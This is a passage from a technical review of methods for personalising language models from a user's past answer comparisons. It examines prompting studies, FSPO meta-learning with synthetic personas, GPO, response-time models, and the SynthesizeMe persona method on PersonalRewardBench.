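Choices alone added 3.7 percentage points on harmlessness and only half a point on helpfulness. Adding reasons helped more, which is consistent with how hard it is to tell from a bare choice which quality of an answer someone preferred. The researchers collected reasons by having annotators watch a replay of their own work and explain what they had been thinking, which took roughly five times as long per item as logging their clicks. The best consistent setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight choices and reasons, gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, though picking the best of 64 combinations tends to overstate the gains.

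The improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. When other annotators' judgements replaced them, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. *APeB* (2026) found the same pattern when models predicted which item a user would choose. Across 500 sessions, three models did substantially better with the user's real history than with no history, but only about as well as with no history when given a different user's history of the same length.

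But He and colleagues also found that the prompted models did not reliably beat the simple rule of always predicting each annotator's most common label. The models were 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The rule uses how often each annotator was neutral, but the prompt didn't show this because the researchers balanced the examples between neutral and non-neutral choices.

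On both tasks, the models were also worse at predicting annotators who often disagreed with the majority, though these are the people who most need personalisation. When an annotator disagreed with the majority on a pair, the models predicted that annotator's label about 36% of the time. A method that always predicts the majority view would score zero on these pairs, as He and colleagues note, but random guessing would score 33%.

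#### How many examples?

Averaged over all the prompt types, four examples gave nearly all the improvement in accuracy. On harmlessness, accuracy rose from 44.4% with one example to 47.2% with two, 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it rose from 49.1% with one to 51.1% with two and 51.9% with both four and eight. A single example was slightly worse than none, perhaps because its preferred response can only be in one of the two positions, so the order can't be balanced.

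That plateau may occur because the models fail to combine the evidence, since choices after the fourth probably still contain useful information. If each choice matches a user's taste 80% of the time, a fifth and a seventh should still help to settle even one broad preference. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) provides similar evidence from data on travel and product choices. It compared a language model that received a user's choices in its prompt with a statistical learner that used Bayes' rule to update its estimates after each choice. On four datasets, the prompted model fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the others, it improved about as fast but started from a lower level.

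### When either answer can be the right one

In most collections of answer pairs, some answers are simply better, so a model can score well without using the user's history. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) prevented this with a synthetic test in which any candidate answer can be the preferred one, depending on the feedback in the prompt. They presented the test in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*.

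This is a harder test because reversing the user's choices also reverses the correct prediction. A model that ignores the history makes the same prediction both times, so it is right only once, however well it judges quality in general.

Under these conditions, Jin and colleagues found that released models struggled both to predict what users would prefer and to write suitable answers. They concluded that fine-tuning is "almost necessary" for a model to use feedback in its prompt. After fine-tuning, small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters outperformed models used as released. This result is easier to interpret than an improvement over a prompt with no examples, because copying well-written answers would not suit users with opposite tastes.

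A released model could fail this test in two ways. It might infer the wrong taste from the choices, or it might infer the right one and then misjudge which answer fits. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, express this as a limit on the total error. Let Δ be the true difference between the user's scores for two answers, and let c be the user's actual taste. D(c) is the difference that the model predicts when it knows that taste, and D(ĉ) is the difference it predicts from the taste it has inferred. Then

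|Δ − D(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error in applying a known taste, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong one. Suppose the carpet user scores the short answer 2 points above the long one. A model told that the user wants brevity predicts a difference of 1.5, so its error in applying the taste is 0.5. If it works from the comparisons instead and wrongly infers that the user wants plain words, it might predict a difference of 0.2. The wrong inference adds 1.3, for a total error of 1.8.

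Pitis and colleagues tested how well models apply a preference stated in the prompt. They had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 paired examples in which one description of the situation favours the first answer and another favours the second. They designed the right choice to be fairly easy given the description, but existing models sometimes failed to take full account of it. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. So some of the trouble Jin and colleagues observed may come from applying a preference as well as inferring it. Pitis and colleagues also found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful user profile, whereas accuracy levelled off at four in the study by He and colleagues.

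### Models released in 2026

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a model released that year can use one user's comparisons between answers, given in the prompt, to predict or write a new answer without further training. The closest is *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026) predict people's choices from their past choices, written instructions, or both. GPT-5.4 matched people's choices 74% of the time with instructions that Claude had written and 71% with instructions it wrote itself.

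The study also found that when Claude and GPT were given a person's past choices and written instructions that supported different predictions, Claude was significantly more likely to follow the written instructions. The same prompt combining comparisons with a stated preference may therefore produce different behaviour in different models.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a related problem, following preferences that users reveal during long conversations. Other papers tend to use the newest models to generate data or judge answers instead of testing them. Puech and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.6 models to write the questions and tutoring answers, and Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges.

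Newer models might well be better at inferring tastes from comparisons, but the older results can't show whether they are. The PersonalLLM result may not carry over, because it depended on giving a small model examples from stronger ones. A current model could often write a better answer than the ones a user chose between a year or two ago. Copying the user's old favourites could then make its answers worse, and losing answers with the wrong label would probably do harm.

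## How is a model trained to adapt from comparisons?

Released models make limited use of a user's comparisons, but Jin and colleagues found that small models used them much better after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning has to teach the model to work out any user's taste from the comparisons in the prompt, rather than teach it one user's taste, because the next user may want the opposite.

### Treating each user as a task

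Meta-learning means training a model on many related tasks so that it can handle a new one after seeing a few examples. For personalisation, each user is one task, and the task is to predict that user's choices. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a user from the training data.
2. Put a few of that user's comparisons in the prompt.
3. Take another comparison from the same user, which the prompt does not contain, and measure how well the model predicts the choice.
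4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the error, then pick another user.

Suppose the user with the stained carpet is in the training data. The prompt contains the comparisons about basil, the sky and wine, and the held-out comparison offers a short and a long answer about the carpet. This user chose the short answer in all four pairs, while another training user saw the same pairs and always chose the long one. The two prompts differ only in their labels, so a model that ignored the labels would make the same prediction for both users and be wrong about one of them. To predict both correctly, it has to learn to use the labels on past comparisons to predict the next choice.

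All users share one set of weights, which stay fixed after training. Unlike in pooled training, the data must record which comparisons came from the same person. Each person must also have made more choices than the prompt will include, so that at least one is left for the model to predict.

### The objective and the loss in FSPO

Singh and colleagues apply this procedure in Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO), using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and prompts with four or eight comparisons. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise an average loss:

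min over θ of E(user i) E(draws from user i) [ L(x, y₁, y₂, c | Cᵢ) ]

Cᵢ is the set of comparisons in the prompt. The held-out comparison consists of a question x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label c for the user's choice. The two averages, written E, are over users and over random draws of each user's comparisons. Training draws a new set for the prompt each time it returns to a user, so the model can't rely on a particular group of examples.

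The loss L needs a score for each answer, but a language model only gives the probability of a text. FSPO gets a score by comparing that probability with the one from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this formula, x is the whole prompt, including the user's comparisons, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. An answer's score rises when training makes the answer more likely than it was at the start. The same model can therefore predict a choice by scoring two finished answers and write an answer by generating text as usual.

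FSPO's main version uses a loss called IPO. Let y_w be the answer the user chose and y_l the one the user rejected. The loss first measures how far training has moved the two apart:

h = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

It then penalises the squared distance between h and a fixed target:

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target is 5. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the short carpet answer by 2 and lowered that of the long one by 1. Then the gap h is 3 and the loss is 4. If h were 7, the loss would also be 4, and training would pull the gap back towards 5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, uses the loss −log σ(βh), where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a Bradley–Terry probability. That loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no target. In FSPO's tests, the two losses performed almost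 equally well.

The IPO loss also shows why training pushes the model to use the labels. For the two carpet users with opposite choices, a model that ignores the labels gives the same gap g in favour of the short answer, so h = g for one user and h = −g for the other. With a target of 5, the average loss is g² + 25, which has a minimum of 25 when g is zero. A model that uses the labels can reach a gap of 5 in the right direction for both users, with a loss of zero.

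Training has two stages. The first uses the same prompts but only raises the probability of the chosen answer. The second starts from the resulting model and applies the IPO loss. Each stage passes through the data once. An experiment took about eight hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

### Predicting a persona before answering

FSPO has an optional step that Singh and colleagues call user description rationalization, or RAT. The model first writes a short persona for the user based on the comparisons, then answers the question given both the comparisons and the persona.

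The model learns this step from comparisons too. It writes several candidate personas for each training user, and the researchers pair them up and mark the one closer in meaning to the user's true persona as preferred. Training with the same loss then makes the model more likely to write the closer persona. This requires a true persona for every training user, which is easy to supply for synthetic users but hard for real people. Once the model can write personas, a service can store each user's persona and reuse it for later questions. That could shorten the prompt, since a persona may take less space than eight pairs of answers.

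In a published example of this step, the true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who loves spontaneous adventures, values long-term financial security and is interested in living in a van. The model described someone thoughtful and nature-loving who puts human connection ahead of technology and material wealth. It based this partly on her choice of answers about Sylvia Plath's poetry and holiday house swaps. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens, conservation work and animal shelters. Singh and colleagues consider the match good. The general temperament is plausible, but the description leaves out her work, age and travelling, and the low priority it gives to wealth fits poorly with her concern for financial security.

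### Making a million comparisons

This kind of training needs many users who have each made many choices, and Singh and colleagues found no large, high-quality public dataset of that kind. They generated 1.378 million examples with language models instead, about 994,000 for training and development and the rest for testing. The data cover three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model writes | How the synthetic users differ |
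|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews of films, programmes and books | Positive or negative, concise or verbose |
| ELIX ("Explain Like I'm X") | Explanations of a topic | Five education levels in the easy version, 550 users with varied expertise in the hard one |
| Roleplay | Answers to everyday questions | 1,500 personas built from age, region and gender |

The approach borrows from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Each synthetic user corresponds to one simulation. For this to work, the users must differ in many ways, and each user's choices must follow a pattern that the model can learn.

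#### Diversity

If both answers in a pair say much the same thing, the choice between them reveals little about the user. Language models tend to produce such pairs. When Llama 3.2 3B answered the same Roleplay question ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, the answers still had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning.

The researchers therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write one answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, following a recipe book and taking a class. This lowered the average similarity to 0.78. Using several models of different sizes to write the answers lowered it further, to 0.71.

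#### Consistency

An LLM judge labels each pair based on the user's persona, but the first personas had too little detail for this. One described a 22-year-old woman in Asia who enjoys local festivals. She asks how to start a career in digital marketing, and one answer recommends freelancing for small businesses while the other recommends building her own website. Nothing in the persona favours either answer, so the label would be arbitrary.

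Arbitrary labels damage meta-learning in particular. If the choices in the prompt have no connection with the held-out choice, the model can't reduce its loss by reading them, so training teaches it to ignore them. Singh and colleagues therefore went through a set of pairs for each persona. Where the persona didn't settle the choice, a model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona so that it would lead to the same choice next time. For example, the festival-goer became someone who prefers hands-on experience and contact with local communities. A model then labelled all the pairs again using the finished persona.

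The researchers measured the effect by having GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and calculating the entropy of its labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits). The labels had an entropy of 0.64 with the original personas, so GPT-4o was close to guessing, and 0.13 with the refined ones. If every pair were equally uncertain, GPT-4o would have given its more common label about 66% of the time before refinement and 97% afterwards.

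This makes the synthetic users far more consistent than people. An entropy of 0.13 means two labels for the same pair would agree more than 90% of the time, whereas people repeated their choices between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If choices match a user's taste 97% of the time, each one shifts the odds by a factor of about 32, compared with 4 if they match 80% of the time. A model trained on such users could learn to give each comparison too much weight and overreact when a real person makes one atypical choice.

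Filling gaps at random can also give a persona combinations of tastes that a language model would not have invented, which Singh and colleagues see as a protection against stereotypes. The travel blogger, for example, also worries about fast food and likes programmes with dark humour. But tastes that go together in real people may then be unrelated in the training data, so the model could infer less about one taste from another.

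The researchers also checked how often users disagreed with each other and regenerated the data when they disagreed too often. Some overlap between users lets a model apply what it learned from one user to another, much as earlier students helped CODuel with new ones.

Singh and colleagues conclude that diversity and consistency are both crucial, but the similarity and entropy figures measure the data, not the models trained on it. They did not report win rates for models trained without the viewpoints or with the unrefined personas. When they varied the amount of data on Roleplay, FSPO won 70.1% of comparisons with a tenth of each user's data, 69.5% with a quarter, 78.3% with half and 82.6% with all of it.

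### Results with synthetic users

All these win rates are against the original Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which saw only the question. GPT-4o judged the answers with the user's true persona in front of it. On Roleplay, both the users and the questions were new to the trained models:

| Method on Roleplay | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 50.0% |
| Prompting without training | Comparisons | 63.2% |
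| First training stage only | Comparisons | 62.8% |
| Variational preference learning | Comparisons, compressed into a vector | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO with the persona step | Comparisons and a predicted persona | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona | True persona | 90.9% |

Without training, comparisons in the prompt raised the win rate to 63.2%. The first training stage, in which the model only imitates chosen answers, did no better. The second stage, in which the model also learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, produced the large improvement.

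#### How much of the gain is personal?

The pooled IPO model is the most important comparison in the table. It was trained on everyone's choices together and was given no information about the individual user, yet it won 72.4% of the time. Singh and colleagues call it "aggregated IPO" on their project page and a population-based approach in the paper.

FSPO beats the original model 82.6% of the time, which is 32.6 points above the 50% that the original model would score against itself. The pooled model beats the original 72.4% of the time, so 22.4 of those points, a little over two-thirds of the gain, did not require any information about the user. The remaining 10.2 points are the best available estimate of what personalisation added. Comparing FSPO directly with the pooled model would have been a better test. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their win rates against the original model imply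 that FSPO would beat the pooled model about 64% of the time.

A pooled model might do so well because some of the training answers came from much larger models, so it could learn to write better answers for anyone. Another possible reason is that the synthetic users shared some tastes, partly because the researchers removed data with too much disagreement. Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, did worse than the pooled model even though it received the user's comparisons.

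#### How many comparisons did it need?

FSPO's advantage over the pooled model appeared only with eight comparisons:

| Comparisons in the prompt | FSPO's win rate on Roleplay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

With one or two comparisons, FSPO did worse than a model given no information about the user, and with four it did about as well. This is odd, because a well-trained model could always ignore the comparisons and match the other model's performance. FSPO may have done poorly with fewer comparisons because it was trained with eight, but the paper does not say whether the researchers retrained it for each number.

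The jump between four and eight comparisons also contrasts with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which released models gained almost nothing after the fourth example. Training may teach a model to combine more evidence. On Reviews, however, FSPO improved by only 2 points from four to eight comparisons. The users in Reviews differ in only two ways, so a few consistent choices should identify them.

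#### How good was the predicted persona?

The persona step raised the win rate from 82.6% to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for the true persona. But the 90.9% came from the original model, which had no preference training, so comparing the two results doesn't fairly test Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the step effectively recovers the user's description. The FSPO model had learned to write answers that these users tend to like, and that training helped even without information about the user. With the true persona as well, it might have scored above 90.9%.

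Eight two-way choices also can't fully identify a persona. Telling 1,500 equally likely users apart takes about 10.6 bits, and eight labels carry at most 8. The travel blogger's persona runs to fifteen sentences on subjects from meals to films. But the model only needs the details relevant to the question, and a rough idea of the user's temperament may be enough to produce a response the judge favors.

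The questions may supply some of the missing information. Roleplay includes questions that only people with a certain trait would ask, for example about retirement or breast cancer screening. If such a question appears among a user's comparisons, the model can infer the user's age or sex from the question alone. The win rates do not distinguish this from learning the user's preferences from their choices.

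#### New combinations of familiar tastes

The Reviews task also tested users of a kind that was absent from training. The training users each had one trait: positive, negative, concise or verbose. The test added "interpolated" users who combined two, such as concise and negative. With eight comparisons in the prompt, the win rates were:

| Method on Reviews | Training types of user | Interpolated users |
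|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| First training stage only | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with the persona step | 92.3% | 84.6% |

FSPO did 6.8 points worse on the interpolated users. Some of that drop probably reflects a harder task rather than unfamiliar users, because the untrained model, which was unfamiliar with all users, did 10 points worse. The model after the first training stage did better on the interpolated users, so FSPO led it by only 2.9 points. FSPO can therefore combine tastes it has learned separately, but every quality in this test had also appeared in training.

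A sample review shows a risk of judging answers by how well they fit a user. Asked to review *The Dark Knight* for a verbose and negative user, FSPO wrote a long, scathing review of its sequel, *The Dark Knight Rises*, instead. The review has the right tone and length for this user, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to know about *The Dark Knight*.

Prompting alone did well on ELIX, winning 92.4% of comparisons on the easy version and 81.4% on the hard one, while FSPO won 97.8% and 91.8%. A model can recognise a preference for primary-school explanations from a few examples without special training. Singh and colleagues reported no results for a pooled model on ELIX or Reviews, so it is unknown how much of those gains came from personalisation.

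GPT-4o both helped build the Roleplay users and judged the answers, which may have inflated the win rates. FSPO's lead was smaller with human judges.

### Two earlier designs

FSPO trains the language model itself and gives it the comparisons as text. Two earlier methods use the same kind of meta-learning differently.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller transformer beside it. The language model turns each question-answer pair into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The small transformer receives a set of embeddings, each with a score for how much a group likes that answer, and predicts the group's scores for new answers. It is trained on one group at a time, with a random number of that group's scores visible and the rest hidden.

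This design fits many examples in the input because each answer takes up one position, whether it has ten words or three hundred. The order of the examples makes no difference, because the transformer receives no information about position and each hidden answer can draw on the visible examples but not on other hidden answers. By contrast, a language model that reads the comparisons as text may give different results when their order changes. The design's disadvantage is that reducing an answer to a single embedding may lose details of wording that the user cares about.

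Zhao and colleagues tested their method on real survey data. They scored each option in a multiple-choice question by the share of a group that had picked it. The groups were 22 segments of the American population, defined by traits such as income or political leaning, and the populations of 14 countries. With Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B as the language models, the method matched the groups' answers better than the strongest alternative did, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. One of the alternatives was a language model fine-tuned to use a group's answers in its prompt.

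These results concern the average opinions of groups on fixed options. The small transformer only scores answers, but a developer could use its scores to choose among a language model's drafts. FSPO's results don't show which design is better, because the baseline that Singh and colleagues label "GPO" is their own first training stage, which uses GPO's training objective without its separate transformer.

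The Preference Pretrained Transformer, from Lau and colleagues, is closer to FSPO because it trains one model to produce responses and uses a DPO loss that takes the user's history into account. The main difference is that FSPO starts from comparisons the user has already labelled, while the Preference Pretrained Transformer starts with an empty history, offers two responses each turn, and adds the user's choice to the history. As the model adapts, its responses improve, so later comparisons are between options the user might want.

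The histories used in training come from a reference model that picked responses at random, but in use they come from the trained model. Lau and colleagues argue that this approximation is reasonable because training also keeps the new model close to the reference.

The experiment had three simulated groups of users, each with its own ranking of the four possible responses. A small six-layer transformer earned higher rewards over 15 turns than a method that trained one model per group and searched 100 blends of the three for the best fit. The transformer also did better for users whose preferences were a mix of the groups' preferences, although it had trained only on the groups. The test questions came from the training set, so the experiment measured adaptation to a user but not to new questions.

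### What a simple model cannot learn from choices alone

Sun and colleagues study meta-learning over users in a setting simple enough for proofs. Their model is the single layer from the first section, which averages a user's labelled feature differences and applies fixed weights. They prove that training this layer has a single best solution and that the weights approach it as the number of comparisons per prompt grows. Any remaining error must therefore come from the layer's design, and they prove that some error remains for certain users even with unlimited comparisons.

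The proof uses an example with one feature. In each pair, the second answer has either one unit more of the feature than the first or one unit less, equally often. A user with taste strength θ picks the answer with more of it with probability σ(θ), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. After many comparisons, the layer's average settles at tanh(θ/2), which is the share of choices for the feature minus the share against. The layer multiplies this average by its fixed weight u and predicts the probability σ(u × tanh(θ/2)). That is correct only if

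u = θ / tanh(θ/2)

The right-hand side is different for weak and strong tastes, so no single weight suits everyone. With u set to 3, for example:

| Taste strength θ | True probability | Layer's average | Layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 80% |
| 2.6 | 93% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 | 95% |

The layer overstates the weak taste and understates the strong one. But it still predicts the answer the user prefers in every row, because the average always has the same sign as θ. The proof therefore establishes an error in the predicted probability, not in the predicted choice. With several features, the same distortion could also change the predicted choice, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

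Sun and colleagues go further and call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures", but their example does not support this. The choices contain enough information to identify the user's taste strength, since an average of 0.46 corresponds only to θ = 1. A model that could apply the inverse of tanh would recover θ. The obstacle is that a single linear layer can't compute this non-linear function, whereas a full-size transformer such as the one in FSPO has many non-linear layers.

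#### Adding response times

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. The evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong. If Δ is the difference between the user's scores for the two answers, the average label is tanh(Δ/2) and the average time is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ). Dividing the average label by the average time cancels the tanh factor and leaves 2Δ, which a linear layer can use directly.

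This result depends on averages. A single choice and a single response time are both noisy, so the proof assumes that many people with identical tastes answer the same pairs, and the error shrinks only as their number grows. A service with eight comparisons from one user doesn't have such averages.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users described by lists of numbers. They trained the single layer and GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on two clusters of users and tested both on a third cluster with different tastes:

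| Model and input | Accuracy on familiar types of user | Accuracy on a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Single layer, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

The results for choices alone matter most for methods like FSPO. Both models adapted well to users like those in training, but much worse to users outside that range. GPT-2 lost 23 points despite its non-linear layers. Adding response times recovered most of the loss but reduced accuracy somewhat on familiar users. FSPO's Roleplay test used new personas, but the same procedure generated both these and the training personas, so the test resembles the column for familiar types more than the column for new ones.

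A second test used real choices by 42 people. Each option was a pair of foods, and the person would receive one of the two at random. GPT-2 saw 4, 8 or 16 of a group's choices and predicted others. For groups left out of training, it was 63.1% accurate after seeing 16 choices without response times and 70.5% accurate with them. The input included each person's ratings of the foods, so the model only had to infer how they weighed one food against another when the outcome was uncertain.

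Neither test involved written answers, where time is a less direct signal of preference. A person takes longer to read 330 words about basil than 30, however strongly they prefer the short version. When He and colleagues added annotators' clicks and reading times to past choices, the predictions got slightly worse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly a person prefers an answer.

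## Does it help to write a description of the user first?

FSPO won more often when its model first wrote a persona from the comparisons, which Singh and colleagues had trained it to do. A developer can also ask a released model to write a persona, then put it in the prompt alongside the comparisons or in place of them.

For the user with the stained carpet, the description might be "wants a sentence or two, even on questions that invite detail". It replaces three pairs totaling 1,040 words, which the model would otherwise have to process with every question. The user can read and correct the description, which nobody can do with a vector, and a service that switches models can pass the description to the new one.

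But a model could also write "a keen cook with no interest in science". This fits the choices too, since two of the questions concern food and the user turned down the long account of light scattering. The model has confused the subjects of the questions with the user's taste and made up a reason for one of the choices. Another model that receives only the description can't detect the error or determine how short the chosen answers were.

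A description that a model writes from the comparisons alone can't contain more information about the user than the comparisons do (the data-processing inequality). It can still help if the next model can use it more effectively than the raw pairs. A fair test therefore compares the description, alone or together with the comparisons, against the comparisons alone rather than against an empty prompt.

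### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran this test on real people's choices. Their method changes no weights. It sets aside some of the user's past comparisons to check its guesses, and uses the rest in three steps:

1. **Explain the choices.** A language model sees a question and its two answers, but not the user's choice. It suggests why the user might prefer one of them and predicts which. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the explanation. It does this ten times with different random sets of comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-out choices.
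2. **Write the persona.** The model turns the surviving explanations and comparisons into a description of the user.
3. **Pick examples.** With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the first step and keeps the examples that best predict the held-out choices.

The final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples, many with an explanation attached.

Suppose the model predicts that the carpet user will choose the long answer about basil because it covers pests. The prediction is wrong, so that explanation is discarded. If the model instead predicts the short answer because it is quick to act on, the explanation is kept. But the explanation that this user already knows about soil and drainage is also kept, because it leads to the same prediction. As with brevity and plain words, only a pair on which the two reasons favour different answers can distinguish them.

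The held-out comparisons might do this, but most users have very few. The method uses half of a user's comparisons to form guesses and a fifth to check them, and the researchers keep the rest for the final test. The median Chatbot Arena user in their data made seven comparisons, which leaves one or two for checking. A useless set of explanations would pass a check on one comparison half the time, so at least one of ten such sets would almost certainly pass. The median user in PRISM, the other dataset, made 22 comparisons, which leaves about four for checking. Even then, if all ten sets predicted at random and independently, at least one would get all four right 48% of the time.

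The method checks the explanations and examples but not the persona. It writes one persona per user and never compares it with an alternative, so it can't reject a bad one.

### A benchmark of real choices

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from two collections of real people's preferences. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer. PRISM is a research dataset in which people from 75 countries each had up to six conversations with various models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers grouped the scored replies into pairs and dropped the pairs with nearly equal scores.

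They then filtered both collections:

| Stage | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which tastes could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs that divided five language models | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

For the third row, GPT-4o-mini removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers, where reasonable people would agree on the answer. For the last row, five large models judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. In those pairs, one answer was usually much better than the other, or the user had made an odd choice by mistake or as a joke.

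The last filter made the benchmark much harder by removing the pairs that a model could get right without knowing anything about the user. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five filtering models and also the largest judge in the main experiment, so its accuracy without personal information is low partly because of the filter, and would be higher on ordinary Arena traffic.

### What the personas added

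The table shows how accurately Llama 3.3 70B predicted the later choices of 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM users in the main experiment:

| What the judge received about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Age, gender, country and similar facts | – | 53.9% |
| A running list of facts from past conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
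| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The 95% margins of error are about 4 points on Arena and 1.2 on PRISM. The persona alone did no better than a prompt with neither persona nor examples, and adding it to the examples did not help. So the paper's main gains, 4.4 points on Arena (over the list of facts) and 3.4 on PRISM, did not require a persona.

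However, the method had chosen the examples by their success on held-out choices, and many came with a written explanation. Describing why a user made a particular choice may therefore help even where a summary of the whole person does not. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test the same examples without the explanations.

Personas helped a smaller judge more. On Arena, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7% with no personal information, 55.1% with examples alone, 59.2% with a persona alone and 61.6% with both, which is about as good as the 70B judge. The 8B model wrote the personas itself, using instructions that the researchers had tuned on the 70B model. On PRISM, its scores in the same four conditions ranged only from 52.8% to 55.2%. A smaller model may benefit more from a summary because it has more trouble comparing several long pairs, although the 3B judge gained almost nothing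 from examples or a persona.

#### More comparisons, and newer judges

With the 70B judge on Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison between 2 and 15, and five comparisons were enough to beat the judge without personal information. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompted models gained little after the fourth example. But the Arena result for each number of comparisons includes only users who had made at least that many choices. The users at 15 comparisons are therefore fewer and more active than those at 2, which could explain some of the rise. Accuracy on PRISM showed no similar trend. Ryan and colleagues suggest that PRISM users' extra comparisons often came from the same few conversations and so added less new information.

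They also tried seven other judges on both datasets. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of the 14 cases, and the exceptions were two Gemini models from 2025 on Arena:

| Judge | Arena, default | Arena, SynthesizeMe | PRISM, default | PRISM, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% | 57.8% |

The Arena data are public, and the researchers think Google may have tuned these models on them, which would explain why the models did so well unaided. Personal information may also help a judge less when it already predicts well. Both losses are small and come from single runs, so they could be due to chance.

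### Do the personas describe the right person?

PRISM participants began by writing a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona was a strong match for its user's statement, and then whether it matched a randomly chosen user's statement.

Personas from Llama 3.3 70B matched the right user 56.1% of the time and a random user about 47% of the time. Personas from the 8B model matched the right user 50.2% of the time and random users about as often. The difference was statistically significant only for the 70B model. The personas contain some information about the individual, but most of the matches came from statements that would suit many people. This may be partly because of the participants' own statements, since a wish for accurate and helpful answers does little to distinguish one person from another.

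The paper prints the personas that ten models wrote for one PRISM user, whose conversations covered a kale salad, a television series about a football club and organised religion. Llama 3.3 70B described a user who likes detailed information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash described one who dislikes long explanations. GPT-4o-mini emphasised balance and multiple perspectives. All three are plausible accounts of a few choices, but the first two would lead to different answers about the carpet.

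Some of the content did not come from the user. The researchers had a search program rewrite the instructions for writing personas, keeping the versions that best helped to predict other PRISM users' choices. The instructions it found for Llama 70B call for a persona that reflects, among other things, an appreciation of contemporary approaches, an interest in art and social justice, and a wish to create positive change, which look like traits of a particular training user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for the kale-salad user includes contemporary approaches, art and positive change, which suggests that Gemini copied them from the instructions.

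A user who read this persona might well delete those lines. That is an advantage over a vector, but Ryan and colleagues did not test whether people notice such errors or whether their corrections improve predictions. They did test moving a finished prompt from one model to another, which generally worked. GPT-4o-mini gained even from prompts that the 3-billion-parameter Llama had written. The size of the model making the predictions mattered more than the size of the one that wrote the persona.

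### A model that knew nothing about the user did better

Ryan and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary reward models on the Arena and PRISM data, without information about who made each choice. The 70B version scored 71.5% on Arena, 9.5 points above the personalised 70B judge's best result, and 63.5% on PRISM, 5.7 points above the judge's best result there.

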